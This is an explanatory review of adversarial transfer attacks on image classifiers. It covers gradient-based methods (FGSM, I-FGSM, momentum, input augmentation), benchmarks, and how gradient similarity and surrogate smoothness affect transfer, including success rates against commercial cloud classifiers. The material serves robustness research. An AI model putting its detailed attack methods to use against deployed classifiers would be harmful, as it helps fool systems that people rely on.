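# Adversarial transferability between neural networks and attacks that fuse logits from intermediate features

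## What transfer attacks are and how transfer is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In image recognition, the change is usually too faint for a person to notice, so a classifier may label a photograph "dog" when it still plainly shows a car. Many adversarial examples also fool models other than the one used to build them. This property, called transferability, matters for security because it can let an attacker fool a model without knowing its weights or architecture. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the example on their own network, the surrogate model, without querying the target model (called the "victim" in many papers), and then gives the finished example to the target.

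*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, calls an attack "white-box" when the attacker knows everything about the target. Among black-box attacks, score-based attacks use the target's output scores for many trial images, and decision-based attacks use only its predicted labels. Transfer attacks need less access than any of these because they use neither scores nor labels from the target. All of these attacks can be either untargeted, where any wrong class counts as a success, or targeted, where only one chosen wrong class does.

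### From pixels to class probabilities

An image classifier is a chain of layers, each of which turns one array of numbers into another. The first array holds the pixel values, 150,528 of them for a 224 by 224 image with three colour channels. In a convolutional neural network (CNN), the early layers slide small filters over the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid whose entries are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Later layers apply further filters to these maps. A vision transformer (ViT), the other main family of classifier, cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a vector and mixes the vectors using an operation called attention. In both families, the intermediate features are the activations, or output values, of the layers between input and output.

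The last layer computes one score per class, the logit. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs behind most measurements of transfer, has 1,000 classes, so a network trained on it has 1,000 logits. The softmax function turns the logits $l_1(x), l_2(x), \dots$ of an image $x$ into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{l_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{l_j(x)}}$$

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss $J(x,y) = -\log p_y(x)$, which is small when the model gives the true class $y$ a high probability. An untargeted attack usually raises the same loss. Backpropagation, which training uses to compute how the loss depends on each weight, can also compute how it depends on each pixel. This calculation requires the model's weights, so the attacker does it on the surrogate.

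*Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, a survey by Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), illustrates how a small change to the input can become a large one as it passes through a network's layers. Two pictures of a car have nearly the same pixels, but the activations for the second are close to those for a dog, and the network classifies it as a dog.

### The first observations of transfer

Attackers fooled spam filters by editing e-mails long before anyone studied such attacks on deep networks; Serban and colleagues date the first publication on the subject to 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and were the first to measure transfer in deep networks. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained two networks with different layer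 sizes on the first half, and a third network with the same layers as the first on the second half. Then they searched for very small perturbations that made the first network misclassify every test image.

These images raised the error to 26.2% for the second network and to 5.9% for the third, which shared no training images with the first. Random noise of about the same size produced errors of only 2.2% to 2.6%, close to the networks' error on unmodified images. When Szegedy and colleagues increased the standard deviation of the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 (on pixel values from 0 to 1), the two errors rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that size still had almost no effect. Two patterns in this first experiment have held up since. Transfer is weaker when the models have less in common, and it grows quickly with the size of the change.

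Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reported that different models often assign an adversarial example to the same wrong class. They made adversarial digits on a deep network and tested them on a softmax classifier with no hidden layers. When both models were wrong, the softmax classifier predicted the same class as the deep network 84.6% of the time.

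In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested transfer between different types of classifier, not only neural networks. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the adversarial digits made for a logistic regression model, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. Neural networks were the hardest to fool in these cross-technique tests, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27%. Papernot and colleagues also attacked commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial images. These were not transfer attacks in the strict sense, because they queried each service 800 times to label training data for the surrogate.

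### The optimisation problem and three ways to attack it

Most transfer attacks solve, approximately, one constrained problem. Given an image $x$ with true class $y$, find

$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{x'} J(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $J$ is the surrogate's loss. The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. With $\epsilon = 16/255$, every colour value of every pixel may move by up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The constraint says nothing about how many pixels may change, and in practice nearly all of them do. Some experiments limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead.

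The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$$

The attack uses the sign of the gradient because the budget limits each pixel value separately. A small perturbation $\eta$ changes the loss by about $\eta \cdot \nabla_x J$, a sum with one term per pixel value. This sum is largest when every value moves by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises its own term. If there are $n$ values and the gradient's entries have average magnitude $m$, the loss rises by about $\epsilon m n$. The increase grows with $n$ even though the limit on each value stays the same, which is why changes too small to see can alter the network's prediction for an image with 150,528 values.

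That argument treats the loss as a straight line between $x$ and the edge of the budget, which it isn't. The iterative version (I-FGSM) therefore takes $T$ smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

The clipping operation moves any pixel that has left the allowed range back to its edge. A common choice is $\alpha = \epsilon/T$.

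Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, changed one thing. Their momentum method (MI-FGSM) keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps along the sign of that sum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})\}$$

Dividing each gradient by its $L_1$ norm (the sum of its absolute entries) keeps one step with a large gradient from outweighing the rest. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much past gradients count. At $\mu = 0$ the method reduces to I-FGSM, and in Dong and colleagues' experiments transfer was best near $\mu = 1$, where all past gradients count equally. A targeted attack replaces $y$ in the loss with the chosen class and reverses the sign of the step to reduce the loss.

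### Why more iterations can hurt

A better optimiser makes better adversarial examples against the surrogate, but often not against other models. The table shows this with success rates (in per cent) that Wang and colleagues measured using a ResNet-50 surrogate. ResNet-50, VGG-16 and Inception v3 are CNNs. The average in the last column excludes the surrogate.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Average, all 13 models | Average without surrogate |
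|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 30.3 | 28.7 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 27.7 | 21.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 38.3 | 33.1 |

Taking ten steps instead of one doubles the attack's success on ResNet-50 and cuts it by a third on VGG-16. The usual explanation is overfitting. Dong and colleagues compare the adversarial example to a model and the surrogate to its training data. In this analogy, a single step underfits the surrogate, while many greedy steps end in a local maximum of the loss that exists only in that network. When they raised the number of iterations from 1 to 10, I-FGSM's success on other models gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. Successive update directions were also more similar with momentum, which fits the idea that momentum carries the search past such local maxima.

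Dong and colleagues also mention a simpler possibility, that steadier directions make the perturbation larger. With $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, I-FGSM changes a pixel by the full $\epsilon$ only if the gradient at that pixel keeps the same sign for all $T$ steps, whereas FGSM changes nearly every pixel by $\epsilon$. Some of the gap between the two methods may therefore come from how much of the allowed perturbation they use.

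Iterative attacks do not always transfer worse than single-step ones. Among the twelve pairs of different, normally trained networks that Dong and colleagues tested, I-FGSM transferred worse than FGSM in ten and better in two. MI-FGSM beat both in all twelve. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) proves that multi-step perturbations have larger "interactions" than single-step ones with the same total step size, meaning that the effects of changes to different parts of the image depend more on each other. The paper also attributes the weaker transfer of multi-step perturbations to overfitting to the surrogate.

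### Input augmentation

Input augmentation aims to reduce overfitting as it does in training, by varying the data. The attack applies a random transformation $A$ to the current image before each gradient computation, so the perturbation must work on many versions of the image. It replaces $\nabla_x J(x_t, y)$ with $\nabla_x J(A(x_t), y)$, backpropagating through $A$ to the original pixels. Three early forms remain common. The diverse inputs method (DIM) resizes the image at random and pads it to a fixed size. The translation-invariant method (TIM) shifts the image by a few pixels, or approximates the effect of many shifts by blurring the gradient. The scale-invariant method (SIM) multiplies the pixel values by several factors and averages the resulting gradients. Later attacks add noise, drop patches of the perturbation, or blend in other images.

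The benefits of augmentation vary with the method and the target model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, adding DIM to MI-FGSM raised the success rate from 57.9% to 71.0% on VGG-16 and from 14.5% to 27.5% on the ViT, and SIM did nearly as well. TIM did not change the rate on VGG-16, though it helped against some defended models. Augmentation can also require a lot of computation, because a method that averages over several transformed copies needs a forward and backward pass for each copy at every step.

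An attack's back-end consists of its step rule, momentum and augmentation. An attack that changes something else, such as the loss or the layer at which the attacker computes it, still needs a back-end for the optimisation. How much the change appears to help depends on which back-end the attack uses.

### What counts as a success

The standard measure is the attack success rate. For a set $\mathcal{A}$ of adversarial examples and a target $f$, the untargeted version is

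$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{x_i^{adv} \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\big(f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\big)$$

that is, the share of the examples that the target misclassifies. For a targeted attack, the count covers only the examples that the target assigns to the chosen class.

Two choices in how transfer is measured can change the result. One is whether to count every example or only those that fooled the surrogate. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), an early ImageNet study, reported both. It concluded that multi-step attacks transfer less than single-step ones. Between two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, the "transfer rate", which counts only examples that fooled the surrogate, was 56% for FGSM and 46% for the iterative method. The error rates over all examples were 52% and 51%. FGSM had fooled the surrogate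 on far fewer images, presumably the easier ones, which would raise its transfer rate. The transfer rate is the relevant measure for an attacker who can discard examples that fail on the surrogate. For an attacker who has to attack every image, the two methods were about equally good on this pair. A stronger iterative attack, aimed at the class to which the surrogate assigned the lowest probability, did worse on both measures, with a transfer rate of 13% and an error rate of 32%, so the paper's conclusion does not depend only on which examples are counted.

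The other choice is how to treat images that the target misclassifies even when they are unaltered. The formula counts these as successes. In the results of Wang and colleagues, every gradient-based attack scores between 39.7% and 49.7% on an adversarially trained network (one trained on adversarial examples), even if the attack does poorly on other networks. The most likely reason is that this network misclassifies around 40% of the clean images. These errors don't raise the scores of targeted attacks in the same way, and all but one of the targeted attacks in the benchmark score 0.3% or less on the same network. There are two easy ways to avoid this problem. Papernot and colleagues counted an example as transferred when it changed the target's prediction, whatever the true class. Other experimenters use only images that every target classifies correctly.

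### Two common benchmarks

Researchers who introduce new attacks tend to choose their own surrogates, targets and baselines, so their results are hard to compare. Two benchmarks each test many attacks under one set of conditions. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) presented TA-Bench in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, and Wang and colleagues presented a newer one.

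| | TA-Bench | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 5,000 from ImageNet, all correctly classified when clean | 1,000 in ImageNet format |
| Budget per pixel value | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| Iterations | 100 | 10 untargeted, 300 targeted |
| Surrogates | 10 | ResNet-50 for most attacks |
| Targets | the other 9 surrogates, plus 15 further models | 8 standard models, 5 defences |
| Measure | target accuracy (lower means a stronger attack) | success rate (higher means a stronger attack) |
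| Surrogate in the average | no | yes |

The ten surrogates in TA-Bench are five CNNs (from ResNet-50 to the newer ConvNeXt-B), four transformers, and one network built from simpler fully connected layers. Li and colleagues assume the attacker has the target's training data, or a model trained on it, but knows nothing else about the target, including how it preprocesses images. They therefore apply each target's preprocessing, such as resizing and cropping, to the finished adversarial example. This made the targets slightly harder to fool, raising their average accuracy against I-FGSM on ResNet-50 from 86.16% to 87.79%. The paper reports accuracy because it makes adding new targets easier. Every target classifies all the clean images correctly, so the attack success rate is 100% minus the accuracy.

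In TA-Bench, average accuracy (AA) is the mean accuracy over the target models for one surrogate. AAA is the mean of AA over all surrogates, and BAA and WAA are the AA for the attacker's best and worst choice of surrogate. Li and colleagues run the attacks that change the loss or the network on two back-ends. One is plain I-FGSM, and the other combines a form of momentum with noise, dropped patches, resizing and shifting. With no further technique added, I-FGSM leaves AAA at 91.58%, and the combined back-end lowers it to 42.42%.

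Wang and colleagues use smaller and mostly older networks: four CNNs (ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). Their defences are the adversarially trained network, a smoothing method that classifies noisy copies of the image, and three systems (HGD, NRP and DiffPure) that try to remove the perturbation before classifying the image. They use MI-FGSM as the default back-end. They advise saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them, since many studies test unrounded pixel values that image files can't store.

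The published averages in this benchmark cover all 13 models, including the surrogate, which can distort comparisons between attacks. Most attacks score close to 100% on the surrogate, and this contributes about 7.7 points to their average. Attacks that are weaker on the surrogate get less from it (3.8 points for FGSM). FGSM leads I-FGSM by 2.6 points in the published average and by 7.0 points when the surrogate is excluded.

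Success rates from the two benchmarks are not directly comparable either. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, I-FGSM succeeds on average 12.2% of the time in TA-Bench and 19.6% on the seven other standard models of Wang and colleagues. Both tests use the same attack and surrogate architecture, but the second allows twice the change per pixel and uses different images and target models.

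## How aligned gradients and smooth models make attacks transfer

A transfer attack takes its directions from the surrogate's loss gradient, so it works only if those directions also raise the target's loss. Whether they do depends heavily on gradient similarity and smoothness. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two models' loss gradients at the same image. Smoothness is how slowly a model's gradient changes as the image changes.

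### Two linear classifiers

The simplest case is a pair of linear classifiers, whose gradients are the same at every image. Suppose the surrogate $F$ computes the score $w_F \cdot x$ and the target $G$ computes $w_G \cdot x$, and the attacker wants to raise the target's score. The gradient of each score with respect to the pixels is simply the weight vector. A step of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient is $\delta = \epsilon\, w_F / \|w_F\|_2$, and it changes the target's score by

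$$w_G \cdot \delta = \epsilon \, \|w_G\|_2 \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two weight vectors. The norm $\|w_G\|_2$ measures how sensitive the target is to its input, and the attacker has no influence over it. The cosine is the fraction of that sensitivity that the step exploits. An attacker with full access to the target would step along $w_G$ itself and get a cosine of 1. With a cosine of 0.1, the step has to be ten times as long for the same effect.

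A cosine of 0.1 is large in high dimensions. The squared cosines between a vector and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so the squared cosine with a random direction averages $1/d$, and a typical cosine is about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 dimensions, that is 0.0026. Random noise would have to be nearly 400 times as long as a step along the target's own gradient to have the same effect. This is why Szegedy and colleagues saw adversarial perturbations transfer while noise of the same size did almost nothing.

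*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) measured gradient similarity between real networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The average cosine between the gradients of a ResNet-18 surrogate and a VGG-16 target was 0.141. This is about eight times the chance level of 0.018 for images with 3,072 dimensions. By the linear rule, a transferred step would need to be about seven times as long as a white-box step to have the same effect.

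With a per-pixel budget, the attacker instead steps along the sign of the surrogate's gradient. Each entry of the target's gradient then changes the target's loss by $\epsilon$ times the entry's magnitude, raising the loss if its sign matches the surrogate's and lowering it if not. The loss therefore rises overall if the matching entries have even a slightly larger total magnitude than the rest.

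### Gradient size, alignment and model complexity

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) applies the same calculation to nonlinear models by treating the loss as linear near the original image. The target's loss then increases by $\epsilon \|\nabla J_G\|_2 \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is now the angle between the two loss gradients. A white-box attack increases the loss by $\epsilon \|\nabla J_G\|_2$, so $\cos\theta$ is the ratio of the transfer attack's increase to the white-box attack's.

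They add a third quantity, the variability of the surrogate's loss, which they measure by retraining the surrogate on fresh samples of the same kind of data and computing the variance of its loss at the attack point. If the loss surface changes a lot between training runs, a peak that the attack finds on one surrogate is probably an accident of that run, and the target is unlikely to share it.

Demontis and colleagues tested all this on handwritten eights and nines. They trained support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers and small neural networks, each in a strongly and a weakly regularised version. (Regularisation penalises complicated fits to the training data.) Surrogates and targets learned from separate sets of 5,900 digits. Two findings held for every type of model:

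- Strongly regularised targets had smaller gradients and were harder to fool.
- Strongly regularised surrogates produced examples that transferred better.

So the property that protects a model from attack also makes it more useful for attacking others. Adversarial examples made on the regularised models also had to change the image more, because these models have fewer nearby peaks in the loss. Gradient alignment correlated with the ratio of transfer error to white-box error, as the calculation predicts. The pattern held when the surrogates had only a fifth of the training data, and it largely held on Android malware, where the attack adds features to a program instead of changing pixels.

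These models are small, though, and the neural networks in the digit tests had just two hidden layers of 50 neurons each. Demontis and colleagues also warn that gradient size and variability are comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm, so their results don't establish that the smoother of two different architectures is the better surrogate.

### Many shared directions, and boundaries close together

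Attacks can use many directions besides the gradient. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr et al., 2017) estimated how many independent directions transfer. Between two fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, the transferring examples formed a 25-dimensional space. This agrees with the view that a perturbation needs only modest alignment with the target's gradient to transfer. If 25 mutually perpendicular perturbations all fool the target, the squares of their cosines with its gradient sum to at most 1, so at least one of those cosines is 0.2 or less.

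Tramèr and colleagues also compared decision boundaries, the surfaces where a classifier's prediction changes. Along a given direction, a data point was on average farther from a model's boundary than the two models' boundaries were from each other. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that this was true even of adversarially trained models. A perturbation that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary may therefore not reach the target's, but one that goes well past it will probably cross both. That would explain why transfer rose so steeply when Szegedy and colleagues enlarged their perturbations.

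Average gradient alignment does little to predict whether a single attack will transfer. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) trained one surrogate and 100 targets on handwritten digits. All had the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. For each of 1,000 images, they made 100 adversarial examples and measured the share of targets each one fooled. The standard deviation of this share was 0.18 over all examples but only 0.02, on average, among examples made from the same image. Transfer depended mostly on the original image and very little on which perturbation the attacker chose.

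Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker who must succeed can't rely on transfer, because it is practically impossible to predict whether a given example will fool a given target. That is fair for an attacker who needs certainty, but the same data suggest that an attacker could learn something useful by training several networks and picking images whose examples transfer among them. The experiment also used perturbed examples that lie very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, where small differences between networks matter most.

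### A lower bound on transfer

The straight-line calculation ignores how the gradient changes between the original image and the adversarial one. A theorem that accounts for this change needs a measure of smoothness. In *TRS*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) call a model $\beta$-smooth if its loss gradients at any two inputs differ by at most $\beta$ times the distance between those inputs. A model with $\beta = 0$ is linear. Zhang and colleagues use a local measure, the largest eigenvalue $\sigma$ of the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. This eigenvalue is the rate at which the gradient changes in the direction of strongest upward curvature. In both definitions, a lower number means a smoother model.

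Yang and colleagues proved a lower bound on the probability of transfer, and Zhang and colleagues restated it for untargeted attacks with the local measure. Let $P$ be the probability that both models classify the clean image correctly and both misclassify the perturbed one. For perturbations of Euclidean length at most $\epsilon$,

$$P \ge (1-\alpha) - (\gamma_F + \gamma_G) - \frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha) - c_F(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon - c_G} - \frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon - c_G}\sqrt{2 - 2S}$$

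The terms are:

- $\alpha$, the largest allowed probability that the attack fails on the surrogate.
- $\gamma_F$ and $\gamma_G$, the two models' error rates on clean images.
- $S$, the lowest gradient similarity at any image in the data distribution.
- $c_F$, a distance that the perturbation covers along the surrogate's gradient with probability at least $1-\alpha$.
- $c_G$, a distance along the target's gradient that is enough to fool the target on any image.

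The two distances depend on the losses and on the curvature:

$$c_F = \min_{(x,y)} \frac{\min_{y' \neq y} J_F(x+\delta, y') - J_F(x,y) - \bar\sigma_F \epsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla J_F(x,y)\|_2}$$

$$c_G = \max_{(x,y)} \frac{\min_{y' \neq y} J_G(x+\delta, y') - J_G(x,y) + \bar\sigma_G \epsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla J_G(x,y)\|_2}$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the largest value of $\sigma$ over the data. A less smooth surrogate has a lower $c_F$, which lowers the bound.

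In the proof, the perturbation moves at least $c_F$ along the surrogate's gradient. The unit vectors along the two models' gradients have cosine $S$, so they are $\sqrt{2-2S}$ apart. The perturbation therefore moves at least $c_F - \epsilon\sqrt{2-2S}$ along the target's gradient. A Markov-type inequality then converts this bound into a probability that the target is fooled.

The theorem is useful as a guarantee only if the right-hand side is above zero. Take the most favourable values: the attack always fools the surrogate ($\alpha = 0$), neither model makes errors on clean images, and $c_F = \epsilon$, its maximum, since a perturbation can't cover more than its own length. Set $c_G = 0$ as well. The bound becomes

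$$P \ge 1 - \sqrt{2 - 2S}$$

The right-hand side is positive only if the similarity exceeds 0.5, and it guarantees transfer half of the time only if the similarity is at least 0.875. It is $-0.31$ at the measured average similarity of 0.141, and $-0.25$ for the best-aligned surrogate that Zhang and colleagues trained, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.219 to the same kind of target. The theorem uses the lowest similarity over all images, so the real values are even lower. Yet with a pixel budget of 4/255, the standard surrogate's examples fooled VGG-16 42.3% of the time.

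If the target classifies even one clean image with more than 50% confidence and the attack on that image fails, $c_G$ is positive. This rules out the negative $c_G$ that could in principle make the bound useful. A favourable $c_F$ is also unrealistic, because a strong attack often leaves the surrogate more confident in the wrong class than it was in the right one, and one such image makes $c_F$ negative. With a positive $c_G$ and a negative $c_F$, the bound can't rise above zero even if the two models' gradients are identical.

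Much of the loss comes from the geometric step in the proof. When the cosine between the two gradients is 0.14, a perturbation exactly along the surrogate's gradient moves $0.14\epsilon$ along the target's gradient. The proof must cover the worst perturbation of that length, so it permits movement of $0.31\epsilon$ in the wrong direction.

The theorem is still true, and the quantities in it plausibly matter. But both papers also use the formula to predict how transfer should change with similarity or smoothness. That inference is weak because the bound is below zero at every similarity anyone has measured here, so the case for the two factors rests on experiments.

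### Why dissimilar gradients are not enough to stop transfer

To prevent transfer, Yang and colleagues trained ensembles, groups of networks that classify an image together, hoping that no single perturbation would fool all the members. They argue that training the members to have orthogonal gradients (a cosine of zero) at the training images works only if the members are also smooth, because gradients that are orthogonal at an image may line up a short distance away.

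They also proved an upper bound for targeted attacks:

$$P \le \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+\bar S}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

where $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on clean images, $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either model gives the attacker's chosen class on a clean image, $B$ is a limit on gradient size, and $\bar S$ is the highest gradient similarity. The bound holds only for budgets small enough to keep the denominator positive. Similarity has a limited role in it. Going from identical to orthogonal gradients reduces the factor in brackets from 2 to 1.71, so small gradients and smoothness can matter at least as much.

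The experiments show more directly that orthogonality alone is not enough. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble trained only for low gradient similarity classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM with a budget of 0.02 (on pixel values from 0 to 1), but 0.0% under a 50-step attack with half that budget. FGSM uses only the gradients at the original image, which the training had made orthogonal, while the iterative attack found directions further from the image that work on the whole ensemble. When Yang and colleagues also penalised the largest gradient they could find near each training image, accuracy under the 50-step attack rose to 50.5%. Penalising gradient size at the training image itself raised it to only 15.7%.

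These were white-box attacks on whole ensembles, so they measure transfer between members only indirectly. They do show that gradient similarity at the clean image can be a poor guide to what happens elsewhere within the perturbation budget. Smoothness makes it a better guide, so it can help a defence by keeping orthogonal gradients orthogonal over larger perturbations, and help an attack by keeping a well-aligned surrogate aligned.

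### Why a little robustness helps

Adversarial training makes networks more robust, and with a small perturbation budget it often makes them better surrogates than standard networks. A large budget removes this advantage. Zhang and colleagues call this the "little robustness" phenomenon and explain it as a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity.

Their argument starts from the loss that adversarial training minimises, the highest loss within distance $\epsilon$ of each training image. That loss equals the ordinary loss plus the extra loss that the perturbation adds. If the image is at a local minimum of the loss, the gradient there is zero, and the extra part is approximately

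$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} J(x+\delta, y) - J(x,y) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma\epsilon^2$$

Adversarial training therefore penalises curvature, and the penalty grows with the square of the budget. This derivation depends on the assumption about the local minimum, but measurements agree with it. As the training budget increased, the average largest eigenvalue of the Hessian dropped sharply and then levelled off, while gradient similarity to standard targets declined gradually throughout. A small budget thus makes the surrogate much smoother with little loss of similarity, but increasing an already large budget reduces similarity further and adds almost no smoothness.

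Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates in many other ways to see whether this trade-off extends beyond adversarial training. Some methods are meant to make the surrogate smoother. Input-gradient regularisation penalises the size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels, and Jacobian regularisation does the same for the gradients of the logits. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. Other methods alter the training data. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels, and label smoothing moves some of each label's probability to the wrong classes.

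The table gives untargeted success rates (in per cent) for ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10, averaged over three training runs. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which is closely related to I-FGSM.

| How the surrogate was trained | ResNet-50, 4/255 | VGG-16, 4/255 | ResNet-50, 8/255 | VGG-16, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.3 | 42.3 | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Adversarial training | 59.0 | 50.3 | 87.8 | 82.7 |
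| Input-gradient regularisation | 62.3 | 55.6 | 96.0 | 93.2 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 74.2 | 65.8 | 94.1 | 91.3 |
| SAM | 76.1 | 64.3 | 97.5 | 94.1 |
| SAM with Jacobian regularisation | 83.1 | 70.1 | 98.6 | 96.6 |
| Strong label smoothing | 32.8 | 28.0 | 50.7 | 46.8 |
| Strong CutMix | 13.5 | 10.8 | 19.5 | 15.7 |

With the same architecture, attack and budget, success on ResNet-50 ranges from 13.5% to 83.1% depending on how the surrogate was trained. At 4/255, adversarial training itself adds 4.7 points on ResNet-50, not much more than the variation of about 3 points between runs. On a DenseNet-121 target, the adversarially trained surrogate did worse than the standard one (65.3% against 70.7%).

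The effect is much clearer on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with ResNet-50 surrogates. At 16/255, adversarially training the surrogate raised attack success from 61.7% to 96.5% on VGG-16 and from 49.3% to 97.5% on MobileNet-v2. The reversal also appears when surrogates from the same experiments are used against commercial image classifiers. At 8/255, success on Alibaba Cloud's service was 18.6% for the standard surrogate, 35.0% after adversarial training with a budget of 1 (in Euclidean length), and 15.6% with a budget of 5. At 16/255 the figures were 52.2%, 82.6% and 60.0%, so the surrogate trained with the larger budget still beat the standard one. These results don't establish whether robust surrogates keep their advantage against very different architectures.

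### How well the two factors predict success

Input-gradient regularisation tests the effect of smoothness fairly cleanly, because it barely changed the average gradient cosine with a standard VGG-16 (0.139 against 0.141). Attack success on VGG-16 at 8/255 still rose from 71.4% to 93.2%. SAM produced less smooth networks than input-gradient regularisation but raised the cosine to 0.196, and it transferred better in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons on CIFAR-10. On ImageNette, it transferred worse in 11 of 12. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple rule that smoother surrogates transfer better, which Demontis and colleagues' results might suggest.

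Similarity alone doesn't reliably predict transfer either. A surrogate trained with mixup, which blends two images and their labels, had a cosine similarity of 0.160 with a VGG-16 also trained with mixup, compared with 0.038 for the standard surrogate. But attacks made on the standard surrogate fooled that VGG-16 more often, 69.3% of the time against 54.4%. This may be because mixup mostly made networks less smooth on CIFAR-10.

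Across all their surrogates, Zhang and colleagues computed how strongly each factor correlated with transfer success. For the ResNet-50 target on CIFAR-10, the correlations changed with the attack's budget:

| Factor | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Smoothness | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Surrogate's accuracy on clean images | 0.12 | −0.05 | −0.26 |

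A small perturbation stays where the original gradient is accurate, so the gradient's direction matters most. A larger perturbation depends more on the gradient staying accurate further out. A regression on similarity and smoothness explained 69% to 92% of the variance in success, depending on the dataset, target and budget.

These correlations are strong, but all the surrogates for a given dataset had the same architecture, so the two factors may not rank different architectures as well as they rank training methods. An attacker also can't measure similarity to an unknown target, which is why Zhang and colleagues suggest combining methods that improved smoothness and similarity in their own tests.

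### Why training changes gradient similarity

The least certain part of the account is why heavy adversarial training lowers gradient similarity. Zhang and colleagues start from the common belief that natural images lie on or near a low-dimensional surface in pixel space, the data manifold. Adversarial examples can lie off this surface, and a larger training budget gives them more room to do so. They conjecture that training on such off-manifold images shifts the surrogate's training data away from the target's, which in turn makes the two models' gradients less similar.

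The data-altering methods provide indirect support. Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing substantially reduced similarity to standard targets on both datasets, and stronger alterations generally reduced it more. Cutout, which hides part of the image but leaves the label unchanged, had much less effect. Strong CutMix surrogates were slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10 test images than standard ones (95.9% against 94.4%), so their poor transfer wasn't due to poor classification.

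This fits the broader idea that a mismatch in training data lowers similarity. It doesn't test the part about the manifold, because none of these experiments separates on-manifold from off-manifold adversarial examples. One test would be to train a surrogate on each kind, with equal budgets, and compare their gradients with the target's. The conjecture also assumes that networks trained on the same data will have aligned gradients. Other researchers attribute this alignment to shared "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label but that small perturbations can change.

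SAM, by contrast, raises similarity without changing the data, and it is unclear why. Zhang and colleagues suggest an explanation that they call speculative. Theoretical work connects SAM to Bayesian learning, in which a model represents an average over many plausible networks, so attacking a SAM-trained network might resemble attacking many networks at once.

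## What different networks learn in common

Zhang and colleagues found that the average cosine between the loss gradients of ResNet-18 and VGG-16 was about eight times the chance level. The reason for this alignment isn't obvious, because networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights after training. The leading explanation is that networks trained on similar data come to rely on many of the same patterns, and these two networks were trained on the same data.

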